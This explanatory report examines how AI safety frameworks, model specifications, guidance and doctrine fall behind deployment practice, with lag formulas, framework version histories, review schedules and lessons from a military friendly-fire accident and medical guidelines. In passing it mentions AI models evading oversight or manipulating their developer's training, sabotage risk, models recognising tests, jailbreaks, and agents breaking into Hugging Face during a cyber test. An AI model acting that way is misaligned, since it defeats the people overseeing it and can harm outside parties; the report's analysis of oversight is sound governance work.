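# Keeping AI safety frameworks and guidance up to date with how AI is deployed

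## What these documents are and how they fall behind practice

AI developers, standards bodies, governments and armed forces write documents that set out how people may build, test and use AI systems. Some of these documents are legally binding, and others are voluntary commitments by a company. Each is written for a model with particular abilities, users and safeguards. When these change and the document does not, staff keep following rules that no longer fit or quietly stop following them. Keeping the document current means noticing the change, revising the text and getting people to follow the new version. It also raises a problem of trust, because a developer that can revise its own safety rules could use a revision to get out of a promise.

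### Four kinds of document

A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the April 2025 version, which OpenAI set out to rewrite in 2026. Under that version, OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. A model that reaches the "High" threshold must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical"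 also needs them during development. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

A company that writes a safety framework also applies it and decides when to change it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it, but each developer still decides most of what its framework says.

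A specification of model behaviour, by contrast, sets out how a model should respond to users, what it should refuse, and whose instructions should take priority when they conflict. OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, guides the staff who train and test its models. What each document covers can change. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion risks from the Preparedness Framework and left them to the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Someone comparing only the old and new frameworks would see that persuasion had been removed, but not where OpenAI had moved it.

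Guidance is advice or rules on building or using AI from a government, a standards body or a developer, and it may or may not be binding. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice falls between binding and voluntary, because companies choose whether to sign it, but signatories use it to meet duties that the EU's AI Act imposes on them anyway. Independent experts drafted the Code in a process that the European Commission ran. One measure, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces, requires signatories to plan ahead of their current systems by defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

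Doctrine is an armed force's official written account of how it operates. In the United States, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues joint doctrine, which guides commanders across the services. Commanders then write plans and orders for a single operation, which bind crews directly. During Operation Provide Comfort, a relief mission begun in 1991 for Kurds in northern Iraq, the air component's director of operations published an Airspace Control Order with flight rules for every aircrew in the coalition. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives the fullest public account of how those rules failed.

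### What the rules have to fit

Deployment conditions are what a system can do, what it can access, who uses it, what they use it for, and which safeguards apply. The move from chat systems to agents changed all of these at once.

A chat system returns text and a person decides what to do with it, so a developer can put most of its protection around the text by screening requests and answers. An agent receives a goal and pursues it by running code, opening files and sending messages, sometimes for days, and nobody reads each step. Giving the same model a password to a company's servers changes the risk but not the model's underlying abilities, so a rule based only on ability doesn't account for the change.

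OpenAI's April 2025 update brought its framework only partly up to date with practice. It listed "Long-range Autonomy" as a research category, meaning an area that could cause severe harm but did not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. The thresholds for tracked abilities therefore did not cover it, and OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests for it. OpenAI also reported that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A rule that requires tests only after each major training run would miss those improvements. The company built automated tests to keep up with the faster pace.

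Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the company, often before public release, makes the rules still harder to apply. The users are staff, and the model may have access to source code and to the systems that train its successor. A safeguard that starts on release day doesn't cover the weeks or months of internal use before it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis of the framework Anthropic adopted in February 2026, describes a new risk category for this setting: a model with extensive access to sensitive assets could manipulate how its developer trains or deploys later systems. Anthropic's new risk reports also cover internal models, but only those the company itself determines could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

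### Six stages of lag

Lag is the time between a change in deployment conditions and when a rule that fits the change takes effect. In a hypothetical case, a company requires a person to approve every command an AI agent runs on its servers. When the company wrote the rule, its agent ran about twenty commands a day. Then the company installs a new model that works through the night and runs four thousand.

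| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | An engineer reads the logs and finds staff approving commands in under a second each | 6 weeks |
| Deciding | The head of security agrees that the rule needs rewriting | 3 weeks |
| Drafting | Two engineers write a new rule: the agent may read files freely, but a person must approve any command that deletes data or contacts an outside network | 3 weeks |
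| Approving | Lawyers and the responsible executive sign the draft | 4 weeks |
| Publishing | The company posts the text and tells its staff | 1 week |
| Applying | Engineers change the permission software to enforce the new rule | 4 weeks |

The lag was 21 weeks, and drafting took three of them. If the company had drafted twice as fast, it would have saved about ten days. Noticing the problem took six weeks, during which nobody was working on it.

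An outsider sees almost none of this. The published text carries one date, at the end of week 17, and doesn't show that the old rule had already been failing for four months or that the new one will not operate for another four weeks. Meanwhile the staff still have to work, and in this example they do so by clicking "approve" without reading.

### Two directions of the gap

At the invented company, practice has changed faster than the text. Some organisations have the opposite problem and promise in writing what they do not yet do.

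Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve that had done so by December 2025. Published frameworks can also be incomplete. Anthropic's earlier framework tied more capable models to higher "AI Safety Levels", each with stricter protections, but Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic never clearly defined the standards for the fourth level. Nobody could therefore have checked whether the company was on course to meet its commitment.

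When practice has advanced beyond what a document covers, someone should rewrite the document. If the document instead promises more than the organisation does, the organisation should first try to keep the promise. Readers should be suspicious of an edit that weakens the text to match current practice, even when the author presents it as an update.

For most frameworks, outsiders can assess fairly well what a company promises but can hardly assess what it does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded published frameworks and found a median score of 18%, against 54% for a composite of the strongest commitments found across the industry. Most companies could evidently promise more, since a competitor already has. These scores cover only the published text, and the study warns that a company with few public commitments may have stronger internal governance than its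 framework suggests, or the reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that outside assessments of compliance remain limited because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standardised external audit exists. It also cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments that found companies had kept them unevenly.

### Why practice leaves the text behind

Safety researchers encountered this problem long before it arose in AI. In *Can we ever imagine how work is done?*, Hollnagel (2017) distinguishes work-as-imagined, the assumptions people hold about how work should be done, from work-as-done, what actually happens. When people plan their own day, the two stay close because they quickly notice a mismatch and adjust. The two diverge when people write procedures for others, usually away from the place of work, with little time and with information that is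 late and partly obsolete. The people writing the procedures also get little feedback, so they learn little.

Hollnagel and Clay-Williams compare expected and actual work without insisting that either is right. Hollnagel also rejects forcing work to match the procedure, because conditions vary too much, and rewriting the procedure to match the work, because the work is a "moving target". He would have managers study what shapes the work and keep its variation within acceptable limits. His argument is a fair warning to anyone who expects a revised document to close the gap for good, but it applies less well to public commitments. If a developer has told the public that it will not release a certain model without certain safeguards, releasing it without them breaks a promise, even if doing so also reveals something about how the work gets done.

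In *Friendly Fire*, Snook, a US Army officer and organisational scholar, called the slow version of the process "practical drift", which he defined as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He drew the idea from a single disaster in Operation Provide Comfort. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear, the crews were highly trained, and an AWACS radar aircraft was controlling both flights.

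The written order required fighters to sweep the zone before any other coalition aircraft entered. In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey describe how practice moved away from the written procedures. Army helicopters flew so often to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone, that they were officially exempt from this rule, but nobody told the fighter pilots. AWACS controllers were supposed to hand each aircraft over to a colleague responsible for the zone. They had stopped doing this for helicopters, probably because these flights were brief and stayed near the border, so two handovers seemed a waste of effort. This worked until the day the helicopters flew deep into the zone. The zone controller did not know about them, and the F-15 pilots believed no friendly helicopters were there.

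The operations plan behind these routines was out of date too. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* dates it to 20 July 1991. The mission changed that September, and according to Leveson and colleagues, commanders reorganised the task force without updating the plan. They also abolished the post that coordinated the Army helicopters with the air component, and did not replace it. The same plan was still in force at the shootdown two years and seven months later. Leveson and colleagues cite testimony that in October 1993 helicopter pilots complained that fighters were locking radar onto them, and asked for radios that could reach the fighters. The radios came after the shootdown. GAO found that within 24 hours of the deaths, commanders had changed the rules of engagement and added helicopter flight times to the daily tasking order. They could draft and approve a rule in a day, but nobody with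 authority had decided to do so in the six months after the pilots complained.

How much of this is drift remains in dispute. Snook attributed the missing handover to a failed computer terminal that disrupted communication between the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues reply that crews skipped the handover for helicopters even when those controllers sat side by side, so the routine needs explaining, not the broken equipment. They also found that no written procedure for handling helicopters in the zone had ever existed, so the crews were partly making up for its absence. Some of the failure was plain disobedience, which an up-to-date text would not have fixed. The Airspace Control Order required the pilots to report an unidentified aircraft to a commander aboard the AWACS, and the director of operations had repeated the requirement a week earlier, but the pilots did not report.

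Snook generalised the case into a cycle, which ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, an article in a trade magazine for safety managers, sets out in four stages:

1. Designed: planners write strict rules on the assumption that each unit's actions directly affect the others.
2. Engineered: people follow the rules, although day to day the units barely depend on one another.
3. Applied: local shortcuts replace the rules, while each group assumes that the other groups still follow them.
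4. Failed: a rare event makes the groups depend on one another, and the assumption breaks.

Managers then tighten the rules and the cycle starts again. Snook argues that tighter rules leave more room for drift because they fit daily work less well. One accident cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests why strictness alone does little to make up for an outdated text.

### Fitting and binding

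Rules need to be revised as circumstances change, as the 1991 operations plan illustrates, and all twelve safety frameworks contain some provision for updates. But a rule that is too easy to change no longer constrains whoever wrote it. A safety commitment matters most when keeping it requires a sacrifice, which is also when its author has the strongest reason to change it.

Anthropic's pledge to pause shows the difficulty. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in safety frameworks, reproduces early and later wording of the pledge. Anthropic first committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with the matching safety procedures. Under the later wording, it will delay as needed only while it believes it has a significant lead. Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to accept it, because they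 think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not follow in practice. They still worry that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points are sound, since a pledge that a company would abandon under pressure protects nobody, but deleting it also spares the company public criticism for abandoning it.

OpenAI's 2025 framework includes an exception that allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it will first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions, apart from the public acknowledgement.

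## Measuring how far a document is behind

An organisation that records the date of each stage can calculate its lag afterwards. To estimate the lag in advance, it needs to know how often it reviews the document and how long a revision takes.

### Review interval and revision time

Suppose an organisation reviews its document every T months and needs P months from the start of a review until the new rule operates. A change in deployment conditions can come at any point between two reviews. If it comes the day before a review, it waits a day. If it comes the day after, it waits almost T months. Over all possible dates the average wait is T/2, and the revision then takes P months:

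- average lag = T/2 + P
- longest lag = T + P

| Review every | Revision takes | Average lag | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 2.5 months | 4 months |

Shortening the revision process by a month reduces the lag on every change by a month, twice the average reduction from shortening the review interval by the same amount. The organisation with annual reviews would still gain more from shortening the interval, because it has more to cut. Quarterly reviews would reduce its average lag by 4.5 months, compared with two months for a one-month revision process.

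The formula optimistically assumes that every review finds every outdated rule. If a review finds a given outdated rule with probability q, the rule stays in place for (1 − q)/q more review intervals on average. When q is one half, that is one extra interval, which raises the average lag from 9 months to 21 for the annual reviewer and from 2.5 to 5.5 for the quarterly one. The lag also no longer has an upper limit for either reviewer.

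Reviewing more often can also make each review worse. Anthropic originally required evaluations of its models every three months. In October 2024 it reported that its latest round had finished three days late and extended the interval to six months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter schedule had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Less frequent reviews can reduce delays if they are more thorough. If each quarterly review finds half of the outdated rules, a rule waits 4.5 months on average before anyone starts revising it, compared with 3 months if a half-yearly review finds them all. But Anthropic was also relaxing a requirement it had just missed, and outsiders have only its own statement as evidence that quality was the reason.

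### Converting months into capability

How much a nine-month lag matters depends on how fast AI systems change. One measure of that speed is how quickly the length of tasks they can handle doubles. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines this length as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. If the length doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) during a lag of L months. With a doubling time of four months, it grows by a factor of about 4.8 during the annual reviewer's average lag and 13.5 during the longest one. For the quarterly reviewer, the factors are about 1.5 and 2.

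Because growth compounds, late cases affect the average more than early ones. Averaging the growth over all possible dates, instead of taking the growth at the average lag, gives a factor of 5.7 for the annual reviewer and barely changes the quarterly reviewer's figure.

Four months is a middling estimate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR calculated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), put it at 4.2 months for the tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The choice makes little difference to a short lag and a great deal to a long one:

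| Doubling time | 2.5-month lag | 4-month lag | 9-month lag | 15-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.8 | 2.6 | 8.4 | 35 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 13.5 |
| 196 days | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 5.0 |

In March 2026 METR corrected its method and lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. It also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its tests contain too few tasks that long, and the strongest models have reached that limit. Using a four-month doubling time for late 2026 therefore extends the trend beyond the range METR considers reliable.

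Even a perfect measurement of task length would not measure risk. A model that can handle tasks twice as long may be no better at causing a particular harm, or it may gain the one step it was missing. Risk also depends on what the model can access. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response, which was largely stronger isolation from the internet, fewer standing privileges and wider monitoring. These measures do not change the length of task a model can complete. The growth factors are useful for comparing review schedules but would be a poor basis for setting a safeguard.

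### Version dates of three frameworks

Outsiders rarely know T or P for a real company. They can see when it published each version.

| Developer | Version | Date | Days since previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | |
| | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 |
| | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 |
| | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 |
| | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 |
| | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 |
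| | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 |
| | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 |
| | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 |
| OpenAI | Beta | 18 December 2023 | |
| | 2 | 15 April 2025 | 484 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | |
| | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | 263 |
| | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 230 |
| | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 207 |

Anthropic looks by far the quickest. Its average interval is 128 days, so the T/2 rule gives an average wait of about 64 days between a change and the next version. The actual average over the whole period is about 132 days, because long gaps cover more of the calendar and a change is therefore more likely to fall in one. With uneven intervals, the average wait is the sum of the squared intervals divided by twice their total, and Anthropic's gaps of 392 and 286 days make up most of the sum of squares.

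The same calculation for Google DeepMind gives an average wait of about 118 days. Google published four versions to Anthropic's nine, but it spaced them evenly, so its average wait was slightly shorter than Anthropic's over the periods in the table. Since version 3.0, Anthropic's average wait has been much shorter, at about 17 days, though its five versions in under five months may partly reflect tidying after a complete rewrite.

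OpenAI has one completed interval between versions of its framework and a second that is still open. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) lasted 484 days before the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced it in April 2025. OpenAI was still applying the 2025 version 504 days later, on 1 September 2026, when *Path to Astra* announced that a new model, Astra, had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The 2025 version therefore had a threshold for this level of capability, but OpenAI had concluded two weeks earlier that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

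Version numbers also don't reflect changes that a company makes in other documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices meet new legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Companies make some edits without a new version number. *Silent Revision* found nine files across the industry that companies had replaced with changed text while keeping the same address or label.

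### Why frequent editing does not prove that a text is current

A new version resets the date on every page, including unchanged ones. Anthropic's framework became version 2.2 on 14 May 2025, and the only change was to a footnote about which insiders its security standard had to guard against. Most of the text under that new date was from October 2024 or March 2025.

An unchanged clause may still be sound, but the published text doesn't show whether somebody has checked it or everybody has forgotten it. A better record would show when each rule was last changed materially and when somebody last compared it with practice. Readers need the second date to tell whether the text is current, and a version history doesn't supply it.

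Repeated edits to one clause can also mean that its authors are struggling to define something. Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research in October 2024, split it in March 2025, and reworded it in February, April and July 2026. The April edit clarified that doubling the rate of progress meant doubling the improvement in AI capabilities rather than doubling researchers' output. If progress normally multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year, doubling the rate means multiplying it by 81. The July edit specified that steady progress would not count, even if it would have slowed sharply without AI's help. In the changelog, Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

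These edits arrived before the company needed them. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. The determination came 125 days after the July edit and was based on what the company expected from future models, which the July wording allows, not on current ones. In a system card (a developer's published report on one model's abilities and safety) dated a day earlier, Anthropic had stated, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not crossed the threshold. The rule was current because staff could apply it when the question arose, which a count of its revisions would not have shown.

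### The rule on internal deployment

Tracing one rule through several documents measures lag more directly than counting versions does. Internal deployment is a good test case because outside researchers pointed out the risk on a known date, and several developers and a legislature later wrote rules for it.

Frameworks had touched on internal use before then. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework, from October 2024, set a lighter standard for internal use under one level of safeguards. A model open to the general public had to withstand intensive attempts by testers to break its protections, while a model for internal use needed access controls and monitoring. The lighter standard makes sense if the danger is a malicious user, since a company can vet its staff, but it makes less sense if the danger is the model itself or a thief who takes it from the company's servers.

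In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published on 17 January 2025, METR argued more broadly that someone could steal or misuse a powerful model before release, or that the model could cause harm by acting on its own inside the company. In April 2025, Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that developers could use internal models to automate their own research while outsiders knew little about it.

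| Date | Rule | Days after METR's article |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI's version 2 requires safeguards during development for models at the "Critical" level | 88 |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind's version 3.0 extends its safety reviews to some large internal deployments | 248 |
| 1 January 2026 | California's Senate Bill 53 takes effect | 349 |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic's version 3.0 brings its riskiest internal models into public risk reports | 403 |

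The rules differ a good deal in scope. An outside review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the new text's emphasis on the internal use of misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend. The reviewer found the proposed safeguards inadequate and thought the text "isn't much of a commitment", because it generally didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. According to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), Google DeepMind already prepared a safety case, a detailed argument that it had reduced the risks to a manageable level, before releasing a model that crossed a relevant threshold. It now also prepares one before large-scale internal deployments, but only for models with advanced abilities in machine-learning research.

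California's law goes further than any single framework because large developers can't opt out of it. Their frameworks must describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and the developers must send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law took effect less than a year after METR's article, which is fast for a legislature but slower than two of the three companies.

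Anthropic's reporting rule shows that a rule can be up to date and still allow a lag. Under version 3.4, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report covers the models in use on a date up to 30 days before publication. By the formula at the start of this section, if reports come every six months with a 30-day delay, a newly deployed internal model waits four months on average for its first report and seven at most. On a three-month schedule with the same delay, the average is 2.5 months and the maximum is four. Anthropic shortens the wait for some models by promising a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed. The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, so if that takes two months of internal use, the public may wait three months in total.

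In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, the critic Nathan Calvin alleges that Anthropic's legal compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the stricter promises are in the voluntary document, which Anthropic's own board can change.

The table's 88 days for OpenAI run only to April 2025, when the company's text recognised the danger. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. It had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which it considered the most dangerous. After the Hugging Face incident it extended monitoring to all reinforcement-learning runs (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all tests that give tools to its stronger models. That was 16 months after the framework and 19 after METR's article. The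 text then fell behind the company's practice. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* listed new guidelines for training runs and reported that the company was still working on a framework to codify them.

These counts all start from the date of a warning, but lag starts when conditions change. Developers were using their own models internally well before January 2025, so the true lags are longer. The dates also don't show that METR's article caused any of the revisions. OpenAI published its revision only three months after the article and had probably begun drafting it before the article appeared.

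### How medicine measures ageing documents

Medical researchers have studied the same problem for longer and with better data. A clinical guideline tells doctors how to treat a condition, and it goes out of date when new trials contradict it or a better treatment appears. To measure how long documents last, researchers use survival analysis, a method borrowed from studies of patients. They follow a set of documents from publication, record when each one stops being valid, and estimate the share still valid after any number of years. The estimate also uses documents that were still valid when last checked, since they are known to have lasted at least until then.

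*Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Shekelle et al., 2001) examined 17 guidelines from a US government agency. The researchers asked members of the original expert panels what had changed and searched the literature for new evidence. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the researchers could not decide on the last. They estimated that a tenth of the guidelines were out of date after 3.6 years and half after 5.8, and recommended reassessing guidelines every three years. The estimates are rough because they rest on only 17 documents, and the 95% confidence interval for the 5.8-year estimate is 5.0 to 6.6 years.

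*How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (Shojania et al., 2007) examined the evidence that guidelines draw on. It followed 100 systematic reviews, which pool the results of all the trials on a question, and looked for signs, defined in advance, that a review needed updating. These included a change in statistical significance, a shift of at least 50% in the size of the effect, and new evidence of harm or of a superior treatment. Half of the reviews showed a sign within 5.5 years, 23% within two years, and 7% by the day of publication. That 7% went out of date during P, while their authors were still writing and the journals were still processing them.

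In *The validity of recommendations from clinical guidelines*, Martínez García and colleagues (2014) assessed individual recommendations rather than whole documents. They sampled 113 recommendations from a Spanish national programme, searched for new evidence on each, and had experts judge whether the recommendation was still valid. About 92% were valid after one year and 78% after four. Roughly one in five was out of date after three years, and they concluded that waiting more than three years to review a guideline may be too long.

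Estimates of how long a guideline stays valid depend on whether they measure the whole document or its individual recommendations. If recommendations aged independently at the Spanish rate, a guideline with ten of them would have only about an 8% chance of being entirely valid after four years. Shekelle's guidelines lasted longer because a guideline can contain a few outdated recommendations before experts decide that the whole document needs updating. An AI framework contains dozens of commitments, and a single expiry date would hide differences in how quickly they become outdated.

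The method would work well enough for AI. A researcher could sample commitments from the published frameworks, state in advance what would make one obsolete, and ask people who run the systems whether each commitment still fits. A commitment might be obsolete if it doesn't mention a new kind of access, or if it relies on a test that every current model passes and so no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. Medicine's mix of expert opinion and independent evidence is also worth copying, because a developer's staff may be the only people who know how a rule works in practice, but they also have an interest in the answer.

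The survival figures for medical guidelines do not transfer to AI frameworks. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 500 in three years, medicine's usual interval. Patients' bodies also change little between editions of a guideline, and new medical evidence mostly appears in public journals, whereas an AI developer can change its product and its users in a week and keep the evidence private. There are also few frameworks to study, and one model release can make many of their clauses obsolete on the same day, which violates the assumption in a simple survival analysis that clauses fail independently.

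"Out of date" also has a clearer meaning in medicine. A medical recommendation expires because new evidence contradicts it, whereas a company may call a commitment obsolete because it has become expensive to keep. A survival study of AI frameworks would have to count that commitment as still valid, even if the company had deleted it.

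## Deciding when a review is due

AI developers and regulators can decide in advance what would show that a rule needs updating, as Shojania and colleagues did for systematic reviews. An organisation can review a document on a set date, in response to an event, or in both cases. Either way, someone has to recognise that a rule no longer fits, and every kind of evidence for that has gaps.

### Signs that a rule no longer fits

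Incidents are the hardest evidence to ignore, but a review prompted by one comes too late for anyone it harmed. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, let companies learn before anyone is hurt. Under the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), both can be grounds for reassessing a safety framework. So can events involving "similar models", including a competitor's. The reporting rules are weaker on near misses, because companies include data on them in a report to the European AI Office only when they see a pattern connected to a serious incident. If there is no such connection, the regulator learns of repeated near misses only if the company decides that they undermine the case for the model's safety.

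The most useful part of an incident report, the analysis of causes, can also arrive last. It would show whether the rule was at fault or somebody broke it. The first report is due two to fifteen days after the company learns that its model was involved, depending on the harm, but the analysis can wait for the final report, up to 60 days after the company has resolved the incident.

Monitoring can detect changes that have not yet harmed anyone. Samwald and colleagues list user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, searches of public forums and known malware, and log analysis as ways to monitor. A developer that runs its own product can see much of how people use the model. It sees much less once customers build the model into their own software, and almost nothing if anyone can download it. Logs also help only if someone looks for the right pattern. The invented company's logs would show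 no breach of its approval rule, and the problem would appear only when an engineer checked how long each approval took.

Red teams, who attack a system to test it, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, find weaknesses before criminals use them. Most of these weaknesses can be fixed without changing the rule. In 2024 Anthropic planned to respond to new jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, by quickly retraining its filters and testing them again. The rule itself needs a review when testers keep getting through in the same way after each fix, or by a route the rule doesn't mention, such as a newly added tool. A test that finds no flaws is weak evidence that the rule is adequate, because the result depends on the testers' skill and access. The EU Code partly addresses this by giving outside evaluators access to the version of a model with the fewest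 safeguards. It also normally bars developers from delaying the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

Staff are often the first to know that a framework needs review. Anthropic lets them report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and choose who receives the report, and it updates its board on these reports every quarter. But breach reports won't reveal a rule that everyone follows but that no longer protects anything. In early 2026 the company added a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. These questions may give better warning than breach reports, since people tend to ask when the text doesn't clearly cover what they are doing. If nobody uses a channel, staff could have no concerns or could distrust it. Anonymous surveys, which Samwald and colleagues suggest, would help a company tell which.

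Exceptions are better recorded. Signatories of the EU Code must report, when they assess their frameworks, any instances in which they failed to follow them and why. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover noteworthy departures from its described safeguards, even temporary ones. One exception may mean nothing, but a third for the same reason suggests that the rule doesn't fit the work. Counting exceptions still misses people who have stopped asking for permission, as the AWACS controllers had when they dropped the helicopter handover. The count can also become an excuse to loosen a rule that is supposed to be inconvenient. Engineers who are forbidden to run untested agents overnight may ask for exceptions every week, but that doesn't show that the rule is wrong.

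Sometimes a rule still makes sense but the test behind it no longer gives a clear answer. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It had promised at the launch of the previous model, Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly stronger model so that it would not rely on those judgements alone. It published the Opus 4.6 report on the same day as its conclusion about the threshold. Outsiders know about this problem with the test because Anthropic chose to disclose it. A developer could also keep reporting confident results from a test that its models have learned to recognise.

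When a rule uses a fixed threshold, anyone can count how many cases it covers. If that number is far higher than the drafters planned for, they should review the rule, even if nothing has gone wrong. For example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code said they had written it for about 5 to 15 companies. They cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years.

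The chairs also wrote that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow the frontier of AI development and consider what it meant for the Office's work, because staff constantly had urgent deadlines to meet. They recommended a separate foresight unit.

### Reviews on a fixed date

A scheduled review goes ahead even if nobody has noticed a problem. Companies that sign the EU Code must assess their framework at least every 12 months, counted from when they put the model on the market. They check whether they have followed the framework and whether it suits the risks of their models, based on how they build and use the models now and how they expect to do so over the next 12 months. Looking ahead makes sense because the text may have to last that long. If the framework needs changing, the company must update it "without undue delay", but the Code sets no specific time limit for the revision.

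California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate". They must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material modification. A company that reviews on time and then takes eight months to agree on a change therefore hasn't missed a deadline. According to the National Law Review, the state's Department of Technology must also recommend updates to the law itself every year from 1 January 2027.

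New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 required developers to review their safety protocols every year against changes in their models' abilities and in industry best practice. That gave developers more guidance on what to look for than California's law, which requires a review but sets no criteria for it. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law.

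Some developers set shorter intervals. In its 2025 Frontier Governance Framework, Microsoft promised to discuss explicitly every six months how the framework might need to improve. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, but these reports cover its models and safeguards, not the wording of its policy. It sets no date for reviewing that wording, and the officer responsible for the policy proposes updates "as needed". About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures. The EU assessment similarly covers adherence, but it also covers whether the framework is adequate.

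Public bodies tend to move more slowly. NIST, the US standards institute, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and expects to hold a review with formal outside input no later than 2028. It also promised to look at the framework regularly before then. Such general advice should age more slowly than a rule about a particular model. Still, if the length of task that AI can complete doubled every four months, it would double 15 times in five years. The chairs of the EU Code recommended reviewing it regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases and guidance from the AI Office in between.

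| Rule or promise | What is due | Longest interval | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, framework | Assessment of adequacy and adherence | 12 months | Any needed update "without undue delay" |
| EU Code, most capable models | Updated report to the AI Office | 6 months, with exceptions | Included in the report |
| California | Review of the framework | 1 year | Publication of material changes within 30 days |
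| Microsoft | Discussion of possible improvements | 6 months | No fixed outcome |
| Anthropic | Public Risk Report | 6 months | Included in the report |
| NIST | Review with formal outside input | About 5 years | A decision on whether to update |

Comparing reviews only by how often they happen can be misleading, because the word "review" covers very different amounts of work. A six-monthly discussion could take an afternoon and change nothing, while a Risk Report takes a team of specialists and goes to the chief executive for approval.

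### Events that trigger a review

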